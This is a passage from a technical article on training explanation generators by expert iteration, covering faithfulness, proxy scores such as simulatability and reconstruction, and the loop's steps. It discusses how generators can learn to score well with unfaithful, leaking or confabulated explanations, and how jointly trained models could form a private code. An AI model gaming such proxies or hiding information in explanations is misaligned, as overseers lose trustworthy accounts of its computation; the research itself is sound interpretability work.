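# Expert iteration for training explanation generators without human-written explanations

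## Expert iteration and the lack of explanation labels

Expert iteration trains a model on the best of its own attempts. The model attempts a task many times, a slower or more careful process picks out the good attempts, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Researchers first used it for board games and have since applied it to language models that explain, in ordinary sentences, why another model produced a given output. It suits this task because it needs no human-written explanations, and people cannot supply correct ones.

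A classifier that sorts machine-learning papers into subject areas, using their text and citations, might label a paper "Reinforcement Learning", the branch of the field in which a program learns by trial and reward. The paper's author wants a one-sentence explanation. A language model might say that the abstract describes an agent learning from rewards, as do several of the cited papers. This explanation is plausible, but the abstract may have had little effect on the classifier's output. The classifier may have chosen the label because of the word "policy" in the title, or because most of the cited papers have the same label.

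The classifier in this example is the *target model*, the model whose outputs or internal parts someone wants explained. The language model that writes the sentence is the *explanation generator*. The usual way to train such a generator would be on thousands of predictions, each paired with its correct explanation. Pan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *GraphNarrator*, built a generator for classifiers of this kind and judged it impractical to obtain annotated explanations of a model's behaviour. Cost is one reason, but even a large budget would not solve the problem.

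### Why people cannot write the labels

Suppose an expert annotator reads the paper and writes down why it belongs under "Reinforcement Learning". Her answer may be excellent, but it gives her own reasons for choosing that category. She cannot see the computation inside the classifier, and reading its parameters would not help her. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They argue that, for similar reasons, people cannot supply the training data either.

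This is clearer when the classifier is wrong. If the paper is about genetic algorithms and the classifier gave it a different label, the annotator can find no good reason for that label. Something in the input still produced it, and a developer trying to fix the classifier would want to know what. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation method should handle incorrect predictions the same way it handles correct ones, and that human-provided answers bias the evaluation towards what the model should have done.

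An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what drove the target model's output. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. If the word "policy" determined the classification, the sentence about agents and rewards is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "the title contains the word 'policy'" is faithful, but many readers will think it too silly to be the real reason. A later paper by the same two researchers, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong.

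Training on human-written explanations would therefore teach the generator the wrong skill. Jacovi and Goldberg use this set-up as an example of plausibility without faithfulness, since a generator that learns from people's explanations will tend towards plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. They are also wary of judging explanations by how much they help users. They imagine a system that highlights supposedly important words in a text, choosing random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision.

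Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge has no cue to discount it. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model computed, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and even between inputs. This helps anyone who wants to train a generator, because a training method can use differences in faithfulness but can't make progress with a standard that every explanation fails.

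### From tree search to sampling

The name "expert iteration" comes from Anthony, Tian and Barber's *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which splits learning to play a game into planning and generalisation. The expert, a tree search, does the planning by exploring many continuations from the current position before choosing a move. This is slow but gives better moves than a snap judgement would. The apprentice, a neural network, learns to produce the same moves without the search. The network then guides the next search towards promising moves, so the search gets stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate. Anthony, Tian and Barber tested the scheme on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their final program, trained without human games, beat the champion program MoHex 1.0. DeepMind independently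 developed much the same scheme that year for its Go program, AlphaGo Zero.

The scheme works because the expert, a search guided by the network, is better than the apprentice, the network alone. Each time the network learns to match the search, a search guided by the improved network does better still. A paragraph of text has no obvious equivalent of playing out the moves, but sampling many outputs and keeping the best takes less computation and also produces something better than the model's usual output.

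In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample several responses to each prompt in a batch and score them with a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer. They then fine-tune the language model (train it further) on the top response to each prompt, and repeat the process until the reward stops rising. In effect, the language model learns to give on the first try what it previously gave only as the best of several.

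Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, divide the process differently, into Grow and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the model samples many outputs for each input. In an Improve step, they discard every output whose reward falls below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, they run several Improve steps on the same batch, raising the threshold each time. On a German-to-English translation benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 with ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 in a run with two Grow steps.

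Researchers differ on whether this is still expert iteration. Gulcehre and colleagues distinguish ReST from expert iteration because ReST needs no planning, though they count STaR, a 2022 method that keeps a model's sampled reasoning when the answer is correct, as a descendant of expert iteration. Pan and colleagues cite both RAFT and ReST as the basis of what they call expert iteration for explanations. In this broader sense, the term covers any repeated loop of sampling, scoring, selecting and retraining.

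Without human-written explanations, expert iteration can only learn from explanations the model already produces some of the time. If a faithful explanation never appears among the samples, no selection rule can find it. Even when good outputs do appear, training may not make the model produce them reliably. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which applied a version of ReST to mathematics and programming problems, reports large gains in first-attempt success but notes that the first-attempt rate may still fall short of the success rate over many attempts.

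### The parts of the loop

For the paper filed under "Reinforcement Learning", one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The developers prepare a *seed*: the prompt, evidence or initial training data from which the first explanations come. It might contain the text of the paper and its neighbours, the label that the classifier gave, and a list of words that a separate analysis found influential.
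2. The generator samples, say, twenty explanations. Each is a *candidate*, a sampled explanation that has not yet passed or failed selection.
3. A program computes a *score* for every candidate, an automatic measure of its quality. It might, for instance, test how well another model can guess the label from the explanation alone.
4. A *filter* turns the scores into decisions to keep or drop. The rule may be as simple as "keep the best two" or "keep everything above this threshold".
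5. The surviving explanations become *pseudo-labels*, machine-made explanations that serve as training targets in place of human-written ones. The generator trains on them.

That is one *round*. In the next round, the retrained generator produces new candidates, ideally better ones, and the program scores them.

A candidate explanation that passes the filter becomes a pseudo-label, even though nobody has established that it is correct. *Beyond Human Data* lists two requirements for its method: a moderately large set of problems or prompts, which people must collect for each new task, and a reward function, ideally one that a computer can evaluate automatically. For explanations, the first requirement takes almost no effort to meet, since every output of the target model is something to explain, so almost all the difficulty is in the reward function.

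### Two other answers to the missing labels

One alternative is to have people judge machine-written explanations instead of writing their own. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, questions along with the correct answers. For each question, they had it generate its most likely explanation and four random samples. Three crowdworkers then marked each explanation as acceptable or not. The questions came from two datasets, one of multiple-choice questions about common sense and one that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

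On the common-sense questions, all three judges accepted GPT-3's most likely explanation 46.3% of the time, but for 79.5% of the questions, at least one of its five explanations was accepted by all three. On the other dataset, the figures were 31.5% and 51.2%. Since the five often included a good explanation, the researchers trained a smaller language model on the crowdworkers' verdicts to pick it out. This model selected a unanimously acceptable explanation for 59.9% of the common-sense test questions, compared with 52.0% when they selected by GPT-3's own probabilities. A perfect selector would have reached 82.0% on this set.

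This is a cheap and sensible way to get explanations that people like. It samples and filters explanations as expert iteration does, but does not retrain the generator. It selects for plausibility. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the answers to explain, and found that it could explain answers it would not have chosen just as well as those it would. They acknowledge that human reasons need not match the model's. A version of their filter that saw only the explanation, without the question, still picked an acceptable one 47.3% of the time, against 30.6% for random choice, which suggests that surface polish accounts for a fair part of what judges approve. Readers' approval of an explanation is therefore very weak evidence of why the classifier filed an author's paper where it did.

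The other alternative gets the labels without people, from procedures that researchers already use to study models' internals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) uses three such procedures. Two of them concern *activations*, the vectors of numbers inside a model, each at one layer and one position in the text.

- For feature descriptions, an automated search looks for the phrase that best predicts where a given direction in the activations is strong. A direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might get the label "city names".
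- For activation patching, the researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether and how the output changes.
- For input ablation, they delete part of the prompt, such as a hint attached to a multiple-choice question, and record whether the answer changes.

The generator learns to produce the results through ordinary supervised training. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe features that were not in the training data. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even a more capable one.

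How far one should trust these labels depends on the procedure. Patching and ablation yield measurements, because someone changed the activations or the prompt and observed what happened, so the result does not depend on anyone's judgment. But they answer only narrow questions, such as "Would the output change without the hint?" Answering the author's "why this category?" requires summarizing many such facts, and no standard procedure writes that summary. Feature descriptions are free text, but they are chosen by an automatic score of how well a simulator's predictions from the phrase match the real activations. This makes them closer to pseudo-labels than to measurements, even though Li and colleagues treat all three kinds of label as ground truth. A generator trained on a procedure's output also learns to reproduce its mistakes.

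Pan and colleagues combine the approaches. They start with an existing procedure that rates the importance of each word and each neighbouring paper, put those ratings into the seed, and use the loop to turn them into better and better sentences.

### No rulebook for explanations

A game of Hex ends when one player's chain connects two sides of the board, so the rules determine the winner and a loss can't be scored as a win. The tree search in the 2017 work could misjudge a position, but the rules still determined the result of each game it played. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked almost as reliably, since a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests.

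Explanations have no such check. The score is only a proxy for the truth, and a generator trained on high-scoring candidates learns to score highly. How much this matters depends on how closely the score tracks faithfulness, and whether it still does once the generator has learned what the score rewards. Results with preference scores are not encouraging. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained agreed with people about which of two responses was better in roughly 75% of held-out cases. In the translation experiments of Gulcehre and colleagues, rewards kept rising with further Grow steps, but human raters' scores were best after only one. The researchers think the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations move away from those it was trained on. The same can happen with explanations, where *drift* means that the score rises over rounds while the explanations become less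 faithful, less supported or less varied.

Translation researchers found that their score no longer tracked quality by showing the output to people who read both languages. Nobody can check the faithfulness of an explanation this way, because readers do not know what drove the target model, which is also why human labels were ruled out. Researchers fall back on other automatic measures, whose results do not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis largely about faithfulness, observes that such measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models. It describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

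## Scoring an explanation with no correct one to compare it with

Every score in use measures something a program can check, such as whether an explanation helps a language model fill in missing words, as a substitute for whether the explanation is faithful. The bad explanations that the generator will learn to write are the unfaithful ones that still score well.

### Restoring hidden words

The importance ratings that Pan and colleagues put into the seed come from a *saliency method*, which estimates how strongly each word influenced the target model's output. Many such methods use gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's confidence in its label changes as the numerical representation of a word changes slightly. The researchers hide the highest-rated words and have a language model guess them twice, once from the remaining text alone and once with the explanation as well. The score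 is the improvement:

information gain = log P(R | G, E) − log P(R | G)

R stands for the hidden words, G for the remaining text of the paper and its neighbours, and E for the explanation. Since nobody knows how many words count as important, the researchers try different cut-offs, for instance up to the top 30%, and average the results.

Suppose "reward" is one of the hidden words in the paper filed under "Reinforcement Learning". The language model gives it a probability of 0.02 from the remaining text alone, and 0.30 when it also sees the explanation that the abstract describes an agent learning from rewards. The gain is log 0.30 − log 0.02 = log 15, or about 2.7 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Gains for several hidden words are added together, and an explanation that makes the hidden words less likely overall gets a negative score.

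The bare list "reward, agent, policy" would earn the same 2.7 nats as the explanation if it also raised the probability of "reward" to 0.30. So would the sentence "The words 'reward' and 'agent' counted against this label", even though it gets the direction of their influence wrong. The score depends on whether the explanation contains or hints at the important words, and hardly at all on what it claims about them.

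Errors in the saliency ratings also carry over into the score. The prompt for Pan and colleagues' generator includes a rated example, a paper labeled "Probabilistic Methods". In its text, "abstract" has a rating of 12.01 and "title" 9.13, compared with 5.20 for "decision" in the title and 5.03 for "93", a fragment of a citation. But the headings "title" and "abstract" appear in the text of every paper in the example, so they can't explain why two papers got different labels. The ratings alone can't show whether the classifier gathers information at those positions or the gradients are misleading. A gradient also describes only the effect of a tiny change, and deleting a word may have a very different effect.

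### Predicting the label

*Simulatability* is how well a reader who has the explanation can predict the target model's behaviour. The reader is usually another language model, the simulator. Pan and colleagues use a version with the same form as their information score, where ŷ is the label that the classifier gave:

prediction gain = log P(ŷ | E) − log P(ŷ)

The weakness is *leakage*, where an explanation scores well because it gives away the answer, not because it gives a reason. Suppose the classifier chooses among seven subject areas, and without an explanation the simulator assigns them equal probability. The explanation "It was classified as Reinforcement Learning" might raise the probability of the right label from 1/7 to 0.99, a gain of 1.94 nats. The maximum possible gain is log 7, or about 1.95 nats.

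Pan and colleagues deal with leakage by masking all label-related information in the explanation before they compute the score. This works for an explanation that only restates the label, because masking leaves nothing to score. It works less well on paraphrases. "The paper is about programs that learn by trial and reward" identifies the category almost as surely as its name does. A stricter mask would catch this sentence too, but it would also remove many honest explanations, since the words that made a classifier choose "Reinforcement Learning" may well be about reinforcement learning.

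Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, leave the explanation intact and correct for leakage in the arithmetic. They worked with the same kinds of task as Wiegreffe and colleagues, common-sense questions and sentence pairs. By their estimate, about 85% of the human-written explanations in the first dataset leak, and about 97% in the second, so they do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. Their simulator predicts the target model's output three times:

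- from the input and the explanation together
- from the input alone, to find out how easy the output was to guess anyway
- from the explanation alone, where a correct prediction counts as a sign of leakage

They split the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups and calculate the benefit of the explanation in each. With C = 1 for a correct prediction and C = 0 for a wrong one, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is:

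LAS₁ = average of C(input, explanation) − C(input) over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the same average over the non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. In the leaking group, the simulator gets 70 outputs right from the input alone and 78 with the explanation, so LAS₁ is 0.10. In the non-leaking group, it gets 12 of 20 right from the input alone and only 9 with the explanation, so LAS₀ is −0.15. Overall accuracy rises from 82% to 87%, but LAS is −0.025 because the non-leaking explanations misled the simulator. Hase and colleagues found a case like this in practice. With explanations from one of their generators, the simulator was right on 93.7% of the sentence pairs, but LAS was −15.8 percentage points.

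Both groups count equally however small they are, so in a dataset where 97% of explanations leak, half of the score rests on the other 3%. LAS is also an average over many explanations, whereas expert iteration has to rank individual candidates. For a single explanation, the difference C(input, explanation) − C(input) can only be −1, 0 or 1, which leaves a lot of ties. When Hase and colleagues trained a generator on simulatability directly, they used a smoother reward:

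reward = α P(ŷ | input, explanation) − (1 − α) P(ŷ | explanation)

The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator, the second penalizes explanations that give away the label, and α sets the balance between them.

None of these corrections makes the score measure faithfulness. If the word "policy" determined the label, an explanation about agents and rewards will still lead the simulator to the right answer, because it is a good argument for that answer. The score also depends on whether the simulator is a person or a model. Hase and colleagues acted as simulators for 600 examples and found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of 12.8 percentage points in accuracy.

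### A penalty for length

Information scores tend to favour long explanations, since every extra word may help to restore a hidden one. Copying out the whole input would do very well. Pan and colleagues therefore add a brevity term, which the selection tries to keep low:

brevity = length of the explanation / length of the input

For a 400-word input, a copy of the whole text has a length ratio of 1, a 100-word paragraph has a ratio of 0.25, and a list of the 40 highest-rated words has a ratio of 0.10. The penalty therefore stops copying of the whole text, but it ranks the keyword list above the paragraph and "It was classified as Reinforcement Learning" above both. Brevity is useful only to balance other scores that an empty or label-leaking explanation would fail.

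### Predicting activations

When the thing to explain is a neuron inside a model, there is no label to leak. A neuron has an activation, a single number, at each *token* (a word or part of a word), and an explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" amounts to a claim about where that number is high. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned this into a score at OpenAI. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, one language model writes the explanation, and a second reads it and predicts the neuron's activation at every token of some test text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations:

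score = average of (a − mean of a) × (s − mean of s) / (spread of a × spread of s)

Here a is the real activation, s is the predicted activation, and the spread is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain no activity at all. Researchers have therefore usually tested explanations on a mix of the texts that activate the neuron most and a few random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that this test can miss errors. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the explanation "years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about 2001. Suppose the test uses five top texts, all containing "2000", and five random ones.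 If one text in ten thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the random texts exposes the error is about 0.05%, and otherwise the explanation can get a perfect score.

They then tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences designed to expose errors. The neuron was active on only 64% of the cases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50% of the cases where the neuron was active. Among these top explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure, so it did not help distinguish better explanations from worse ones.

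The 64% is the explanation's precision and the 50% its recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain why a score needs both. Their example is a neuron that is active for pets, with six test pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. One way to combine the two is to count the pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, then divide by the number that do at least one of these. This gives 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 only for the right answer, "pet".

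Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for scoring explanations by making the concept labels far too narrow or far too broad and checking whether the score dropped. Only five passed. Correlation was one of them, but it failed when computed on a mixture of top and random texts. A very common check is to show people the top texts and ask whether the explanation fits them. This measures only recall, so an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal", would pass.

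Other scores test only whether a language model can use the explanation to sort texts, without predicting exact activation values. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, apply them to *features*, which are directions in the activations that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder picks out because each tends to have a single meaning. In *detection*, the language model reads a mixture of texts and marks those that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the language model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. An explanation that names the right tokens but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

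Sorting is also much cheaper than predicting activations. In a 2024 blog post on the same project, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, put the cost of scoring a million features with a small commercial model at $125 for detection or fuzzing and $4,700 for predicting activations. The difference matters when a training loop scores many candidates per feature in every round.

The choice of test texts remains a problem. In the post's example, a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random texts contain "stop" in any other context, so few would show this. EleutherAI suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions, which should include near misses.

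Any such score also partly reflects how easy the feature is to describe. In *intruder detection*, the judge sees no explanation and picks out the text that does not belong with the others. For 56 features, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that human accuracy on this test has a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. This dependence on the feature does no harm when comparing candidate explanations for the same feature, but a single threshold across all features would mostly select explanations of the easy ones.

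### Writing new texts from the explanation

Instead of searching for test texts, a language model can write them. It reads the explanation and produces texts that should activate the feature, and the researchers run the target model on them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, who use this score for training, take the highest activation that any of the texts produces:

score = maximum activation of the feature over the texts written from the explanation

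Two explanations of one feature both sounded reasonable, and only running the target model on text written from each showed a difference between them. The existing explanation was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The text written from it, about a button on a web page, produced an activation of 0. The explanation from the paper's own generator named the programming language Dart and several of its components, and the text written from it produced an activation of 135.54.

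This score penalises vague explanations but not narrow ones. Given the explanation "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", a language model will write texts that all activate the feature, so the score won't show that the explanation leaves out "won't". Taking the maximum also means that a single lucky text is enough, so an explanation that lists many unrelated topics has more chances to hit the right one. SASC, a method Atkinson and Feucht describe, instead compares the average activation on the new texts with the average on unrelated text. This removes the advantage of a single lucky text but still doesn't penalise an explanation for what it leaves out.

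### Rebuilding the activation

An explanation can also describe a whole activation vector instead of a single neuron or feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score such explanations by translating them back. Their generator turns the vector into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text into a vector without having seen the original. The closer the new vector is to the original, the better the explanation. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

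FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between original and rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance between the originals and their mean)

If the vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the mean vector would have an FVE of 0.

The target model supplies the correct answer, and a vector with thousands of numbers is much harder to guess than one label out of seven. But the formula only requires that the reconstructor can decode the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the explanation doesn't have to be readable, or even related in meaning to the vector. Since the two models train together, they could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the bullet points carries information. To check, the researchers shuffled the points,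 paraphrased the explanations and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of a code.

False details are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation wrongly said that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is *confabulation*, specific content in an explanation that its source does not support. An explanation with such errors can still score well, because a wrong detail on the right subject probably still helps the reconstructor find roughly the right vector. When the researchers deleted single claims from explanations, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. The pattern was noisy in individual texts, so the score is weak evidence for any particular claim.

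### Changing something and rerunning the target model

None of the scores so far can reliably tell whether the "Reinforcement Learning" label came from the rewards in the abstract or from the word "policy" in the title. The obvious test is to replace "policy" with "strategy", leave everything else alone, and run the classifier again. If the label changes, the explanation about "policy" has predicted something that the explanation about rewards did not. A score built on this idea uses many edits:

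score = number of edits for which the prediction from the explanation matches the new output / number of edits

Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, a term from the subtitle of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Unlike ordinary simulatability, it concerns outputs that the target model has not produced yet, so the explanation cannot repeat them.

Most small edits to a long text don't change its label, so a reader who always predicts "no change" will be right most of the time, and an explanation that supports no particular prediction can look good. Edits for which rival explanations lead to different predictions are far more informative. Deleting a word may also leave a garbled title unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the label could change for that reason alone. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. If the citations would have been enough to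 produce the label without "policy", removing "policy" changes nothing, even though it contributed to the original output.

For neurons and features, researchers can change the activations themselves. Bills and colleagues proposed replacing a neuron's real activations with the ones predicted from its explanation, then comparing the target model's output with its normal output:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

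The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, measures the change. A score of 1 means that the predictions can replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 means that they do no better than a constant. Because this score takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. They ran the target model on "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activations of neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001. Across similar tasks involving years, numbers, verbs and locations, neurons with high-scoring explanations usually had about as much effect as random ones, with numbers the only exception. A neuron can be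 active on years without the rest of the model using it to work out the next year, and comparing activations alone doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Some features are easier to explain by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the target model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the input. For these they use an *intervention score*. They alter the feature while the target model writes, and measure how much more likely the explanation seems to another language model after it reads the altered text than after it reads normal text:

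intervention score = average log P(explanation | altered text) − average log P(explanation | normal text)

A strong enough intervention makes the target model produce nearly the same output every time. That output is trivial to describe, so the comparison is fair only between interventions of equal strength.

### A language model as judge

The easiest method is to show a language model the target model's input and output along with the explanation, and ask it for a rating. The score is the average rating or the share of claims the language model approves, and the method works for any target model.

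A judge model works well for claims it can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to extract claims from explanations and compare each with the original text. They found it generally reliable, with occasional mistakes. Such a judge would catch an explanation that cites the word "policy" when it does not appear in the title.

Like a human annotator, the judge can only rate plausibility, not determine whether "policy" influenced the classifier. Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale and found no clear relation between the ratings and LAS. The strongest predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could infer the answer from the explanation alone. For the sentence pairs, explanations that leaked the answer averaged 3.21, compared with 3.02 for those that did not. Language models trained on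 human preferences may well have the same bias, in which case a judge would encourage the leakage that the other scores try to correct.

### Which scores consult the target model

Most of these scores use a single record from the target model, such as an output or a set of activations, collected before anyone writes an explanation. Another model then judges how well the explanation fits that record. Only a few scores involve running the target model again to test what a particular explanation predicts. These tests are the hardest for a merely convincing explanation to pass, and they usually take the most compute.

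| Score | Does it consult the target model? | What another model decides | A bad explanation that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring hidden words | Once, beforehand, for the saliency ratings | How likely the hidden words are | A list of copied keywords |
| Predicting the label, with or without a leakage correction | Once, for the output | Which output the explanation points to | A good argument that had no part in the output |
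| Predicting activations, detection and fuzzing | Once, for the activations on the test texts | Where the feature should be active | One that is too broad, if the test has no near misses |
| Writing new texts | Yes, again for each explanation | What the new texts contain | One that is too narrow, or a long list of topics |
| Rebuilding the activation | Once, for the original vector | What vector the text describes | One with false details on the right subject |
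| Rerunning on an edited input | Yes, again for each edit | What the explanation predicts, and often which edits to make | A vague one, if most edits change nothing |
| Rerunning with changed activations | Yes, again for each change | What the activations should be, or how well the explanation fits the new text | One that fits a trivial effect of a very strong change |
| Language model as judge | No | The entire rating | A fluent one that gives away the answer |
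| Brevity | No | Nothing, since a program counts the words | A bare restatement of the label |

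## Running the loop: seeding, sampling, selecting and retraining

To run the loop, developers need a target model, a set of inputs to explain, a generator and at least one score. Below, x stands for one input together with the target model's output for it, e for an explanation, and p(e | x) for the probability that the generator writes e when it receives x. The full procedure is:

1. Run the target model on the inputs and record its outputs or activations. Set some inputs aside for testing.
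2. Prepare a seed for each input. If a prompt alone does not produce usable explanations, fine-tune the generator briefly on existing ones.
3. Sample n candidates for each training input from the current generator.
4. Remove exact duplicates and score the rest.
5. Apply the filter, and limit how many candidates any one input can contribute.
6. Fine-tune on the survivors, starting either from the original model or from the latest version of the generator.
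7. Score the retrained generator's explanations of the inputs set aside for testing. If they have improved, go back to step 3. If not, stop and keep the previous version.
8. If the generator needs evidence that will be expensive or unavailable later, train another model on the collected explanations to work without it.

### What the generator starts from

Retraining requires some candidates to pass the filter. If each candidate passes independently with probability a, the chance that at least one of n passes is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With eight candidates, this chance is 83% when a is 0.2 but only 8% when a is 0.01, so the seed has to raise the pass rate to a useful level.

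A generator that receives only the paper and its label has no more information about the classifier than a human annotator. If the seed also contains saliency ratings, as in the work of Pan and colleagues, and "policy" has a high rating, some candidates will probably mention that word. The ratings require an extra computation on the target model for every input, usually with access to its gradients.

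Including the target model's output in the seed also carries a risk. STaR, the 2022 method for training on a model's own reasoning, puts the correct answer into the prompt for problems the model can't solve. *Beyond Human Data* reports that in preliminary experiments this substantially increased the number of solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. An explanation generator always receives the answer, because its task is to explain that label, so the same kind of faulty reasoning may well appear throughout its explanations.

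When the evidence is text, a prompt with one or a few worked examples is usually enough to start. It needs no training, and it sets a standard layout so that a program can score every candidate in the same way. But candidates tend to resemble the examples. If the only example explains a label by pointing to words with a related meaning, most candidates will probably do that too, and explanations such as "the title contains the word 'policy'" will be rare.

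Prompting alone is not enough when the evidence is a vector, because an untrained generator has trouble interpreting it. To explain a feature, He and colleagues insert its vector into the generator's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt. They first fine-tune the generator on existing explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects machine-written descriptions of features. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its generator to reproduce the text an activation came from, which is always available. Its results also show that this supervised stage matters. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the text's content a reader could recover, the generator scored 0.46 after supervised training alone, while two methods that put the activation into an untrained model scored 0.03 and 0.12.

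The supervised stage should probably be short if its labels are poor. Neuronpedia's explanations have the faults that the loop is supposed to remove, and a generator that has learned to imitate them closely will rarely write better ones to select for retraining.

### How many candidates, and how varied

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, and the *temperature* controls how strongly it favours the likely tokens. The model computes a number z for every token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z / temperature). If two tokens differ by 1 in z, the one with the higher z is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 4.2 times as likely at 0.7. At a temperature near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so all candidates are nearly the same.

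For explanations, variety in the reasons matters more than variety in the wording. Twenty rephrasings of "the abstract describes an agent learning from rewards" will score about the same, leaving no clear best one to select. A higher temperature makes it more likely that one candidate mentions the citations and another the title, but it also produces more garbled sentences and invented details. He and colleagues sample at a high temperature and then discard features whose best and worst candidates have scores that are too similar. *Beyond Human Data* uses a temperature of 0.7 and samples from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. This more cautious setting suits mathematics and code, where one wrong token can ruin a solution.

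The number of candidates varies widely. *Beyond Human Data* draws 32 per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem in each round, while Zhao and colleagues draw eight per activation. Drawing more candidates brings quickly diminishing returns. On average, the best of eight scores higher than 89% of what the generator writes, the best of 16 higher than 94%, and the best of 64 higher than 98%. Going from eight to 16 doubles the computation needed for scoring but produces a new best candidate only half the time. If scoring reruns the target model for each explanation, even eight candidates may require a lot of computation.

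Sampling the same number of candidates for every input also gives easy inputs more than they need and hard inputs too few. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that a model needs many samples to get even one acceptable solution to a prompt it finds very difficult. An input with a pass rate of 1% needs 100 candidates on average to produce one that passes, while an input with a pass rate of 50% needs two. Developers can sample in small batches and stop once an input has enough passing candidates. They should still set an upper limit, since a candidate that passes after hundreds of failures may have passed because of a scoring error.

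### Choosing what to keep

The simplest filter is a single threshold for all candidates, such as "keep everything above 2 nats". It has a clear meaning and rejects every candidate below the standard, but it favours inputs that are easy to explain. If the generator writes 20 candidates for each of two papers, and 16 pass for the first but only one for the second, the first paper has 16 times as much influence on training.

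*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows how little of the training data can come from hard problems. It trained a small language model on 100 counting puzzles, 34 of them hard, meaning that the model had solved them at most once in eight attempts. Hard puzzles supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions that passed the filter, or about 7% of the training data.

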